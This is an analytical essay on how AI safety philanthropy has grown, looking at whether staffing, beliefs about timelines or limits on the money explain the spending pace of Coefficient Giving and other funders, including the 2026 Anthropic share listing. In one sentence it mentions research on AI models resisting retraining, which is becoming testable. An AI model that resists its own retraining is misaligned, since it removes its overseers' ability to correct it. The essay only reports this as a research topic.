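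Young scientists suffered most. Laboratories had used the extra money to hire postdocs, researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs, and the number of permanent positions grew more slowly. The success rate for scientists seeking their first major NIH grant fell from 20.5 percent in 2003 to 14.7 percent in 2006.

Recruitment can fall sharply even if nobody cuts the budget. For example, a field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5 percent of them each year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 researchers in two years, it would have to recruit about 300 a year. After that, it would need only 75 a year to stay at 1,500, so three-quarters of the openings would disappear. If the field took ten years to reach 1,500, it would recruit between 100 and 125 people a year before dropping to 75.

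Freeman and Van Reenen also argue that fast growth costs more because disruption rises faster than the number of new laboratories. If the cost of disruption rises with the square of the number opened in a year, opening ten in one year costs 100 units, while opening two a year for five years costs 20.

There is little sign that the doubling of the NIH budget produced a matching increase in scientific output. In *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, Sachs looked for a jump in publications to match the budget. Freeman and Van Reenen summarize the result as steady growth in American biomedical publications after 1999. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with others who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published.

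Paper counts don't measure quality, and nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore don't rule out that it led to more and better science, but they think slower growth would have achieved more. In *Double research funding?*, the economist Adam Jaffe, who strongly supports increases in science funding, concluded that the surge had hurt American life scientists.

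AI safety could adjust more easily than biomedical science in some ways. Its fellowships last months, while scientists may spend a decade as students and postdocs, and people who can't find a nonprofit job can often work in the AI industry. But its training programs are growing faster than the supply of people who can supervise their graduates. If giving triples in 2026 and then merely levels off, many of that year's 2,000 or more fellows will be looking for work just as organizations stop expanding. The field also depends on one funder for about half of its philanthropic money, much as biomedical scientists depend on the NIH.

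The advice to grow slowly applies less well to AI safety because it assumes that research will be about as useful in ten years as it is today. A funder that expects transformative AI before then may reasonably accept some waste to get the work done in time.

### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

The best evidence that organizations can cope with sudden wealth comes from the Center for Effective Philanthropy's study of MacKenzie Scott's gifts. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), the last of the study's three annual reports, draws on a survey of nonprofits that received money from Scott between 2020 and early 2024. The leaders of 813 organizations replied, 43 percent of those invited. The typical gift was $5 million, equal to 77 percent of the recipient's budget for the previous year, with no restrictions on how or when to spend it.

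Only 2 percent of the leaders reported a major challenge with the gift, and 17 percent reported a minor one. Seven percent expected a lot of difficulty covering continuing costs once the money ran out, and another 21 percent expected some. Other funders were much more worried. In a separate survey of 243 foundation leaders, 62 percent listed a possible funding cliff among the greatest drawbacks of Scott's approach, and 36 percent listed recipients' inability to handle such large gifts.

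The researchers also used tax records to compare recipients with nonprofits similar in size, issue area and sources of income. Recipients' spending grew by nearly 50 percent in two years, compared with about 25 percent for the others. After two years, recipients also had twice as many months of expenses in reserve as the others. Recipients avoided a funding cliff partly by spending slowly. Those that received their gift in 2020 had typically spent 60 percent of it by mid-2024.

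The earlier surveys gave similar results. In the first, 73 percent of 277 respondents were hiring more staff (Fortune, 2022). The second found few unintended consequences (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds*, 2023).

These findings don't measure how much good each extra dollar did, and there are other reasons to discount them. Leaders have little incentive to say they wasted a gift, and those who had trouble may have ignored the survey. Scott's team had picked organizations with stable finances, experienced leaders and evidence of results, so these organizations might have outgrown the comparison group even without her gifts. The Center had also received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study.

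The results are most relevant to established AI safety groups. The typical recipient, with 50 staff and a $7 million budget, was larger than many AI safety organizations. Recipients with budgets below $2.8 million reported no more trouble than larger ones, so small size alone doesn't seem to be a problem, but rapid growth may be. Growth of 50 percent in two years is about 22 percent a year, far slower than some AI safety groups would have to grow to spend $10 million quickly. A funder that wants to follow Scott's example should therefore let grantees save the money, even though this delays the spending.

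### The case for accepting some failures

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, argued during the 2022 boom that the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little than by wasting money. People criticize an organization that goes wrong but not a founder who never starts one, so a funder that rejects every doubtful project will look prudent even if it misses something very valuable.

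He gave an example in which a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each and 99 achieve nothing. The remaining grant reveals a way to spend $100 million that does 20 percent more good per dollar than the funder's next best use of the money. That discovery is worth an extra $20 million, twice the cost of all 100 grants. The funder would break even with a success rate of one in 200.

This is a good argument for small experiments that could lead to something much larger. It doesn't justify a careless $20 million grant, because by then the funder is paying to expand the project, not to learn whether to expand it. The funder also has to recognize success correctly. If the new project were only 5 percent better than the alternative, the discovery would be worth $5 million and the experiments would lose money overall.

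MacAskill calculated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion for about $200 million, or $150 for every dollar spent. That figure included the FTX fortune, which shows how fragile such estimates can be. He thought the return looked very good even without FTX, but a strategy that relies on a few huge successes can look much better than it is if one of them is false.

A bad grant can also do harm beyond wasting its budget. In a discussion of the LTFF's rejected projects, a commenter from Manifund compared two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding them all yields a net gain of 600. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each but three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding them all yields a net loss of 1,000. The commenter believed that the best projects are much better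 than the worst ones are bad, and therefore favored taking chances.

That may not be true of every kind of AI safety work. One application on the LTFF's list used the right vocabulary and had endorsements from community members, but the fund's managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research to make AI more capable. A grant like that might speed up the technology the funder wants to make safer. An organizer who represents the field badly could also drive away people whose help it needs. A funder can be generous with a reading group or a small experiment while remaining strict about projects like these.

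### Telling healthy failure from inflation

A funder's failure rate means little without knowing the size of its grants and whether it renews the failures. Suppose one funder makes 100 first grants of $100,000, and 70 fail. It stops funding those projects and gives more money to the rest. Another funder makes ten grants of $10 million, and three fail, but it renews all ten. The first funder has lost $7 million, while the second has lost $30 million and is about to lose more, even though its failure rate is less than half as high.

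Healthy failures should be mostly small and early, and their number should be close to what funders expected. If investigators give each of 50 risky projects a 20 percent chance of success, about ten should succeed. If only three did, the investigators were probably too optimistic. With a true 20 percent chance, three or fewer would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, provided the projects didn't all depend on the same event. Coefficient Giving already asks its investigators to predict how grants will turn out. It could publish how accurate those predictions were before and after its giving grew, without naming any grantee.

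Written standards would help in the same way. The head of the advocacy group that several AI safety funders had turned down urged them to score applications against published criteria, as some conventional foundations do, and to let staff overrule the score if they explained why. Scores can reward whatever is easiest to measure, which is a drawback in a field where the most important results may take years to appear. But unless a funder recorded the standard it applied in 2024, nobody can tell whether it applied a lower one in 2026.

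Funders also have to let failed projects end. Unlike an unprofitable company, which eventually runs out of money, a weak nonprofit can continue as long as donors support it. MacAskill praised No Lean Season, a global development program that closed after a randomized trial found less benefit than its staff had hoped and other difficulties forced it to end a partnership. Its staff published their reasons for closing. Few AI safety projects can run a trial like that, but a funder and grantee can agree in advance on what would justify more money, such as a useful tool that outsiders adopt or a research lead who can train others. If funders keep renewing grants to organizations that miss those goals, while pay rises and few projects close, they are probably inflating weak projects.

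## Whether staffing or timeline beliefs better explain the spending record

Each of the four explanations for slow spending predicts a different pattern in when giving rises and how well the extra grants do.

| What limits spending | What should raise spending | What should happen to quality | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few investigators | Hiring more of them | It holds steady as spending rises | Spending jumps before new staff can start work |
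| Too few good uses for money | Growth in the number of strong organizations | It falls if a funder spends more anyway | Spending multiplies and the extra grants do as well as the old ones |
| A belief that transformative AI is far off | Shorter forecasts | No clear prediction | Forecasts shorten and spending stays flat |
| Limits on the money | Higher asset values, new donors or looser restrictions | It holds steady if good projects were waiting | Assets fall and spending keeps rising |

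Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offers the best test because it has funded AI safety since 2015 and has explained many of its decisions in public. The test is still weak because it covers one funder over about a decade, and that funder chose both how much to give and how many people to hire. If its leaders decided to double their giving and then hired people to do it, staff and giving would rise together even though neither caused the other. Progress in AI also shortens timeline forecasts, raises the price of technology shares and gives safety researchers better models to study, all at the same time.

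### The record before 2025

| Year | Giving by Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About $1 million, alongside Elon Musk's $10 million | Open Philanthropy was entering the field |
| 2022 | About $25 million for technical AI safety | Its technical grantmakers had left, its assets had fallen, and ChatGPT came out in November |
| 2024 | $46 million for technical work, $168 million for AI safety overall | A new technical team was forming |
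| 2025 | $157 million for technical work, $351 million overall | The technical team had three investigators and a large open call |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected overall | Good Ventures was speeding up its giving to all causes |

In the early years, Open Philanthropy had a reason to be patient. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) quotes a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over those years is about 0.5 percent a year. A funder could expect its investments to grow faster than that, so it had little to lose by waiting. An even chance of transformative AI arriving within three years would imply a risk of about 21 percent a year.

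There was also little to fund. In the annual letter of March 2026, Berger recalled that a lack of talent and strategic clarity had held back the early AI safety grants, which mostly went to training programs and new research centers. Spending in the first years is therefore consistent with both a belief that there was time and a shortage of good uses for money, but it shows less sign of a shortage of investigators.

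The years 2022 and 2023 are a better test of whether timeline beliefs drove spending. ChatGPT and its successors made rapid AI progress much harder to dismiss, but Open Philanthropy's technical giving was still close to its 2022 level in October 2023. If beliefs alone had determined spending, it should have started to rise. The number of investigators doesn't fully explain spending either, because Ajeya Cotra, working almost alone, directed more money than a larger staff had in earlier years.

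Money was also tighter then. Open Philanthropy reported in its review of 2023 that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered to about three-quarters of their peak. The FTX collapse had also left a gap in AI safety funding. Yet over the same two years Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its total annual giving, to more than $750 million, and more than doubled its staff, to about 110. Lower asset values evidently didn't stop it from expanding, though they may have made it more cautious about a field whose results it doubted.

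Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024, but its total giving that year was roughly $670 million, less than in 2023, judging by the rise of more than 50 percent that took it to over $1 billion in 2025. Some of the new people worked in communications and other support jobs, and new investigators take time to become useful. Even so, total headcount is a poor guide to how much a funder will give in a particular year.

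### Why technical spending was "too slow"

Open Philanthropy reported in early 2025 that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. About half went to benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do. Berger wrote that this pace had been too slow and that Open Philanthropy was now trying to catch up.

One reason was that qualified senior people were hard to hire. Cotra had moved to tracking progress toward advanced AI and planning for its possible arrival within a few years. Open Philanthropy couldn't find an outside senior replacement with long experience in technical AI safety, so Peter Favaloro took over in late 2024.

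Berger also said that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed by what its earlier technical grants achieved. A funder that thinks its past grants did little good has a reason to spend less even if it is fully staffed, and less reason to search hard for new investigators.

Berger thought the remaining reason was that Open Philanthropy had not updated fast enough on how AI progress was raising the potential returns to technical work. Many risks that researchers had once discussed only in theory, such as a model resisting retraining, were becoming possible to test in real systems. This belief concerns how useful research would be, not when transformative AI would arrive. The two beliefs tend to change together, because more capable models are evidence for both, but a funder could expect transformative AI soon and still think nobody had a useful experiment to run.

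Only one of Berger's reasons concerns staff, and Berger didn't say how much weight each deserves. Information security supports the staffing explanation more clearly, because believing the problem was important had not been enough to move money toward it. Open Philanthropy had recognized early that somebody might steal an advanced model's weights, but Berger wrote that it had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff for this work, which had no clear owner inside the organization.

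The same review shows that the overall pace of spending was partly planned. Good Ventures was approaching the yearly spending it would need for its founders to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Such a plan can run for decades, and money set aside for the 2050s can't reduce the risk from AI that arrives in 2030. Berger called it a central and open question whether to advise the founders to spend significantly faster because of AI, so as of March 2025 the largest AI safety funder had not yet decided whether shorter timelines should change its budget.

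### The year the technical team tripled

The best evidence for the staffing explanation is Jake Mendel's report that the technical team then tripled in about a year and its grants more than tripled, with no clear fall in impact per dollar. Berger later gave slightly higher totals for the grants.

Mendel's team had three grant investigators at the end of that period, which implies one at the start. The table shows two estimates of how much money each investigator moved. The first divides by the three investigators at the end of the year, and the second divides by two, the average if the team grew evenly from one to three during 2025.

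| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, by Mendel's figures | $40 million | Over $140 million | 3.5 times |
| Grants, by Berger's figures | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
| Money per investigator, by year-end staff | $40–46 million | $47–52 million | Up about 15 percent |
| Money per investigator, by average staff | $40–46 million | $70–79 million | Up about 70–75 percent |

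By the first staff count, giving rose almost in proportion to staff, as the staffing explanation predicts. By the second, the added staff account for a doubling of giving, and something else explains the rest. The first count is probably more accurate because much of the team worked for most of the year. Mendel had joined about a year before writing, and Favaloro mentioned hiring junior grantmakers before the team's open call in early 2025.

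The case is still far from a clean experiment, because the open call for technical research appeared while the team was growing. The team planned to give out at least $40 million through the call within a few months, about as much as it had granted in all of 2024. The new staff account for some of the call's effect, since they helped write it and read the replies. But one investigator with the same call might also have granted much more than $40 million by funding the most obvious applicants.

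At the same time, Coefficient Giving introduced a different approval process for this call to help the team move faster. Berger reported more than 200 technical grants in 2025, or almost 70 for each of the three investigators. An investigator with 1,200 hours a year for grants could spend only about 18 hours on each, compared with an average of roughly 160 hours per grant across the AI safety staff. Generalists shared some of the work, and Berger's count may not match the public lists, which show only 226 grants for all of AI safety. Still, the technical team must have done very little work on many of its grants, and simpler approvals probably made that easier.

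Good projects were also becoming more common. Berger's account of the growth starts with AI capabilities. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that better models had made experimental safety work more tractable, and that a shortage of money and colleagues, rather than of useful research directions, was now holding the field back. If so, the same three people might have found far fewer grants worth making in 2022.

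Shorter timelines and a larger budget may also have contributed. Early in 2025, one of Coefficient Giving's goals was to prepare to act faster if transformative AI turned out to be close. Its giving to all causes rose by over 50 percent that year, but its technical AI safety grants grew by about 240 percent, so a larger overall budget can't explain most of the difference.

The claim about quality deserves the most doubt, because the people who made the grants also judged their quality, and Mendel made the claim while recruiting more grantmakers. Many of the grants were also less than a year old, too recent to know what the research would achieve. The team could fairly say that new proposals looked as promising as the old ones. That makes a severe shortage of good projects less likely, but it doesn't show that the extra $100 million or so did as much good per dollar as the first $40 million.

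If Berger's technical figures are part of the wider AI safety totals, Coefficient Giving's other AI safety grants rose 59 percent, from about $122 million to $194 million. Program staff across all its catastrophic risk teams had been growing by about 26 to 36 percent a year. Giving on the other teams therefore also rose faster than staff, but it rose much more on the team that tripled. This is slight evidence that investigators were in short supply and that other causes were also increasing giving.

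### What shorter timelines should do to spending

The case for timeline beliefs rests partly on what Coefficient Giving's leaders have said about their own timelines. In the March 2026 letter, Berger admitted expecting, on some level, in each of the last few years that AI progress would slow. Berger added that people who expected AI sooner had made better predictions, and that continued rapid progress now looked like the default. Berger had spent most of a long career at Coefficient Giving on global health and US policy, and at first doubted that AI work was as important as colleagues thought. Berger became sole chief executive only shortly before 2025, so these doubts probably had less effect on the AI budget in earlier years.

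Luke Muehlhauser's recruiting post of May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, also opened with the pace of progress. He cited an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, and a growing expectation among AI company employees that AI would fully automate AI research within a year or two. The leaders were clearly changing their minds about the pace of progress while giving rose, but it is harder to say how much that should have changed their spending.

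Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a formal model of this decision in 2022 and concluded that AI safety funders should probably spend faster. In such models, a funder weighs the growth of its investments against the risk that AI arrives before it has spent them. The answer depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, meaning how much less good each extra dollar does than the one before.

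A simpler example shows why. Suppose a funder has $100 million and can spend it now or at one later date, by which time any money it has kept will have doubled. If transformative AI arrives first, the money it kept does no good. Let *x* be the amount in millions that it spends now, *p* the chance that AI arrives first, and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when returns diminish faster. The expected good is:

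*x*^*a* + (1 − *p*) × (2 × (100 − *x*))^*a*

Doubling the spending at either date produces 41 percent more good when *a* is 0.5 and 87 percent more when *a* is 0.9. The table shows how much the funder should spend now.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Returns diminish quickly (*a* = 0.5) | Returns diminish slowly (*a* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $44 million | $2 million |
| 50 percent | $67 million | $67 million |
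| 80 percent | $93 million | Almost $100 million |

If returns diminish slowly, a funder that raises its probability of short timelines from 20 to 80 percent goes from saving nearly all its money to spending nearly all of it. If returns diminish quickly, the same change only about doubles what it spends now, because it already wanted to fund the best projects both now and later.

When a field has little absorptive capacity, a funder's returns diminish quickly. A funder that sees few good projects may therefore respond only mildly to alarming news about AI, so flat spending doesn't prove that it ignored the news. Berger made a similar point about whether Good Ventures should speed up its spending. A major factor, though not the only one, was whether Open Philanthropy could find opportunities to spend the money quickly and cost-effectively.

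The example leaves out that early grants build the capacity to use later money, which is a reason to spend early even if AI is decades away.

### The jump in 2026

Staff numbers alone don't easily explain giving in 2026. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Its investigators didn't have enough time to both expand existing grantees and create new ones, and Berger was willing to prioritize longer-term growth. Two months later, Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, almost three times the 2025 total.

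The hiring round meant to relieve the shortage was still accepting applications on May 24. Muehlhauser thought a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. At $30 million each, it would take about 22 new people to raise giving from $351 million to $1 billion. Ten recruits at that rate would add $300 million over their first year, which would extend into 2027. People hired in 2025 surely helped, but larger grants must account for most of the increase.

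Good Ventures' giving to global health suggests that a factor largely unrelated to AI safety investigators affected its spending. Open Philanthropy directed $87 million in 2024 to charities that GiveWell recommends. It initially allocated $175 million for 2026, then raised that to $1 billion in July. In November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion more for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028.

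The possibility that AI may arrive soon does not make malaria nets more useful. Reid attributes the increase mainly to Cari Tuna's and Dustin Moskovitz's long-standing wish to spend faster, and gives two reasons for doing so now. First, charities need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums. Second, much more money is likely to arrive soon, from Good Ventures and others, and donors do the most good in global health when they spread their spending so that somebody funds the best opportunities every year.

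The two-date example shows how much the second reason can affect current spending. If returns diminish quickly and there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives before the later date, the funder should spend $44 million now. If it then learns that other donors will give $100 million to the same projects at the later date, it should spend $66 million now, even though its forecast of AI hasn't changed.

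Good Ventures sped up its giving in both fields during the same year, so its founders' wishes and their expectations about money are a likely shared cause. Shorter timelines could still have added to the growth in AI safety spending, and might even have influenced the founders' wish to give faster in general, though Reid doesn't offer that as a reason.

The comparison also shows that committing money is much easier than granting it. By November 30, Coefficient Giving had funded only 30 of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, worth $373 million of the $1 billion. A shortage of investigators at Coefficient Giving can't be the main reason for that delay, because GiveWell does most of the investigating for these health grants, so Coefficient Giving needs few extra staff for them.

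### When urgency slows spending

Shorter timelines can reduce how much money a team gives away. As Muehlhauser's team came to expect transformative AI sooner, it closed its open call on AI governance and turned to active grantmaking, which takes far more staff time per dollar.

The effect on spending can be large. For example, four investigators might have 1,200 hours each and, using the earlier invented figures, need 40 hours for a $2 million renewal and 400 hours for a $2 million grant to a new organization. If they spend a quarter of their time on new organizations, they can fund three and renew 90 grants, for a total of $186 million. If shorter timelines persuade them to spend three-quarters of their time on new organizations, they can fund nine but renew only 30 grants, for a total of $78 million. Their greater urgency would then have cut spending by more than half, and they would be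 correct to say that they need more staff.

Spending can fall when forecasts shorten, so the simplest test of timeline beliefs is unreliable. A grantmaker's report of a staff shortage may also be true even if the shortage is partly a result of changed beliefs about AI. The effect can take years to appear. A funder that expects slow progress has little reason to hire. If it changes its mind, it has to recruit and train people before it can act, so its earlier beliefs leave it short of staff in the meantime.

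Whether this shift makes sense depends on how soon AI arrives. Berger hoped that some of the new organizations would grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. If AI companies automate their own research before then, a new organization may barely have finished hiring. Existing groups could use the money sooner, but only for work that somebody already does. Berger expected some of Coefficient Giving's teams to mostly expand current grantees and others to try to create new ones.

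By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was searching publicly for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives and describes critical problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. A public call may reach founders the staff would never have met, which could save some search time, but the staff would still have to decide which founders to trust with a new organization.

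Staff losses also limit spending when they leave a funder with enough people to check proposals but too few to decide which proposals it wants. Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving researchers on AI strategy, left in 2025. Berger was glad that other organizations now did this kind of work, but saw a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a plan for what to fund.

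### Money that some groups can't receive

Good Ventures also restricts what it funds. Benjamin Todd wrote in January 2025 that it had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and organizations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the website LessWrong. Many think tanks outside the United States were wary of seeming to depend on an American donor. Good Ventures' status as a private foundation also limits its support for political work.

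An investigator at Coefficient Giving may think highly of an organization on this list and still be unable to offer it Good Ventures' money. Hiring more staff or believing in shorter timelines wouldn't change that. This helps explain why Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had to seek money from regrantors while Coefficient Giving was planning to give away hundreds of millions of dollars.

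Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety grants it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends in the field. This suggests that Good Ventures' restrictions on what it funds exclude some very good projects. The estimate doesn't show that the restrictions lower total spending by much, because Good Ventures can give the same money to research organizations it is willing to fund. The restrictions would reduce the total only if too few acceptable projects met its bar.

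New donors can fill some of the gaps. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In 2025, their contributions more than doubled to over $200 million, while the team that works with them grew from two people to ten. Attracting money with fewer restrictions therefore also takes staff, though not the same staff who investigate grants.

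### The Anthropic listing

The largest new source of money is probably Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, according to Pollard. Forbes estimated earlier in the year that each co-founder held just over 1.8 percent of the company. At that level, the co-founders' pledges would cover about a tenth of Anthropic, though the proportion is probably a little lower now because the company has since issued more shares.

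MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on the first Friday. With 13.4 billion shares outstanding, the company's market value fell from about $1.5 trillion to $1.2 trillion. A 10% stake would have lost about $30 billion on paper within days, 16 times what all the AI safety funders in Manifund's table expected to give in 2026.

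Many employees will have to wait until at least spring 2027 to sell most of their shares. But under the company's prospectus, current and former employees, along with officers and directors who weren't founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. At Friday's closing price, those shares were worth about $28 billion. If their owners gave 1 percent of that to AI safety, the total would be $280 million, more than any funder except Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026.

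Holders may sell another 1.3 billion shares between December 15 and February 2, and about 1.7 billion more shortly after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. The agreements that restrict sales cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that don't exist yet, such as those employees may receive through stock options. Roughly four-fifths would still be locked after all these releases. Founders and investors hold many of these shares, so the proportion an ordinary employee can sell may differ.

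According to Stan, Berger has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Five percent of that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, and new donors may prefer medicine, education or other causes.

If the money does arrive, its supply will limit spending much less, and a shortage of grantmakers could limit it more. 80,000 Hours warns that funders may take years to spend the new money because they have so few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so this warning isn't independent support for what Coefficient Giving says about itself. New donors could avoid the shortage for a while by giving large sums to well-known organizations, as Coefficient Giving did in 2026.

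### If AI companies crash

Most of this expected money depends on AI companies keeping their value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. Chen wrote the questions for a strategy meeting in October and collected comments from about five people who knew the field. Anthropic's model Claude had put the chance at 10 percent. One commenter, though generally optimistic about the companies, would have guessed higher.

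Chen also suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the donors behind SFF and Good Ventures, had much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, the field's old and new donors could lose money at the same time, and a group that found a second funder for protection might find that both funders' wealth depended on AI.

A 10 percent chance of losing 80 percent of the money is an expected loss of 8 percent over two years, before counting any gains in the other cases. A donor might accept that risk with an investment, but it is harder to accept for a grantee that has hired people based on the donor's promises. Selling some shares early and paying for several years of work in advance would protect grantees from a crash, but the donor would give up part of the gain if the shares kept rising.

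One commenter wondered whether a crash might not matter so much, because money for AI safety would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. By the logic of the spending models, a delay to transformative AI gives funders more time and makes each year's grants less urgent, so a crash that came with such a delay would shrink their wealth when they had the least need to spend quickly. A funder that believes this has less reason to sell its AI shares, since it expects to be richest when it most needs the money.

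The argument fails if the companies lose their value for some other reason. Chen gave the example of a government shutting Anthropic down in favor of another company's AI. Progress might then continue at almost the same speed while many of the people who had planned to fund safety work lost their fortunes. Funders who agree on the odds of a crash may therefore disagree about how much to sell now because they expect different causes.
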